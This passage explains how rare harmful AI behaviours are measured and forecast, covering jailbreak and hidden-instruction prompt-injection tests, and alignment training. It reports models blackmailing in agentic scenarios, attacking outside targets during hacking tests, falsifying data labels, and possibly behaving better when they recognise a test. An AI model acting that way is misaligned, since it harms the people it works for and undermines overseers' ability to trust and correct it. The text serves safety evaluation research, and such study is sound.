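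Reinforcement learning has little direct effect on outputs this rare. In the simplified softmax model used earlier to explain coverage collapse, suppose a prompt has one acceptable response with reward 1 and one harmful response with reward 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, halving the harmful response's probability takes about 58 updates if it starts at 10%, and about 5 million if it starts at one in a million. These figures assume exact gradients, whereas with ordinary sampling nearly every batch would contain no harmful response to learn from.

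### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A model with an average failure rate of one in a million might fail 1% of the time on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the riskiest prompts in a small test to estimate how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set will be.

They call the chance that a prompt produces a given harmful behavior its elicitation probability. For one exact harmful text, they can calculate this without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. This lets them measure probabilities far too small to estimate by counting. The forecast then takes four steps:

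1. Calculate the elicitation probability $p$ for each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, where $n$ is the expected number of prompts in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

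Jones and colleagues assume the line is straight, and motivate this with extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides $-\ln p$ for the riskiest prompt by the same constant. Suppose a test with 1,000 prompts gives the first two rows below.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
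| 100 | $10^{-6}$ (measured) |
| 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ (measured) |
| 10,000 | $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1 million | $10^{-1.19}$, or 6.5% (forecast) |

Each exponent is two thirds of the one before. No prompt in the test came close to producing the harmful text regularly, but the forecast is that one prompt in a million would produce it about 6.5% of the time.

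Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, using Claude models of that time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the chance that any of the sampled responses would match the harmful text were typically off by a factor of about 20, even with 1,000 test prompts. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 300. It also underestimated the risk of the worst prompt 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

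The forecasts apply imperfectly to real use. They use the probability of a single harmful text, which understates the risk because the same information can be expressed in many ways. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time. None of the tests extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and all drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, whereas attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail. The forecasts also assume a shape for the distribution of the prompts most likely to succeed, as forecasts of coverage do for the hardest problems.

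### Repeated attempts in safety tests

For harmful behavior, pass@k measures the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with repeated conversational jailbreaks, and the model passed at $n$ attempts only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. Gray Swan, a security company, tested Astra with instructions hidden in web pages, files and other outside content. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios for Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

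That figure doesn't show how often a more persistent attacker could succeed. By the reasoning behind the bound in the forecasting section, an attacker with 150 attempts could succeed in anywhere from 8.5% to 59% of scenarios, depending on how evenly the vulnerability is spread across them. Measuring success at several numbers of attempts narrows this range, so Gray Swan's results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts are more useful than the 15-attempt result alone.

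Tests of dangerous capabilities may also underestimate what a model can do if it has been trained to refuse. On 60 questions about obstacles to creating a biological threat, Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and partial answer as correct, the score was 90%. The adjusted score is a cautious estimate of what an attacker could learn after getting past the refusals. OpenAI describes its capability tests as lower bounds, since better prompts, fine-tuning or longer runs could reveal more capability.

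How much repeated sampling helps an attacker also depends on whether the attacker can check the outputs. A hacker can run an exploit and see whether it works. On some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges, Astra succeeded legitimately in 1.3% of runs. With 100 independent runs per problem, it could solve anywhere from 1.3% to 73% of them, depending on how evenly its successes are spread across problems. A novice who gets 100 different laboratory protocols can't check them as a hacker checks exploits, and may be unable to pick out the one that works. Pass@k at large $k$ is therefore a better measure of the risk in hacking than in biology.

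### Does training reach the rare failures?

There is good evidence that alignment training mostly brings out behavior the model is already capable of. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking challenges where attacking outside targets could help. The model behaved maliciously in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A sentence in a prompt can't teach a model much, so the model must already have been able to stay within bounds. Claude needed only a small amount of advice data and succeeded in scenarios unlike those in the training data, which also supports this view.

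Training can reduce even rare failures that never appeared in a training batch if it changes a general tendency. The simplified calculation above leaves this out because it gives each response its own score, whereas real models share parameters across situations. Rates of some uncommon failures have fallen. In a test by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100.

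But even lower rates can make a failure likely over many runs. At a rate of 17 in 10,000, the chance of at least one falsification in 1,000 runs is still 82%. Apollo considers its low rates weak evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model often recognized that it was in a test. If a model avoids a behavior when it is observed, the measured rate would be too low.

The benefits also depend on which situations the training covers. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, and Kutasov and colleagues think this is why the model misbehaved as an agent. In situations this training didn't cover, it relied on what it had learned from pre-training text, including science fiction about AI. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail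 rate was near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.

This makes the choice of training prompts as important as the quality of the responses. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to chat-based safety training, but left the users' requests unchanged. The model never needed the tools, yet its behavior as an agent improved faster. Claude Opus 4.5, trained with the broader methods, scored 0% on the tests for blackmail and similar behavior. Kutasov and colleagues caution that this score doesn't guarantee safe behavior in every situation.
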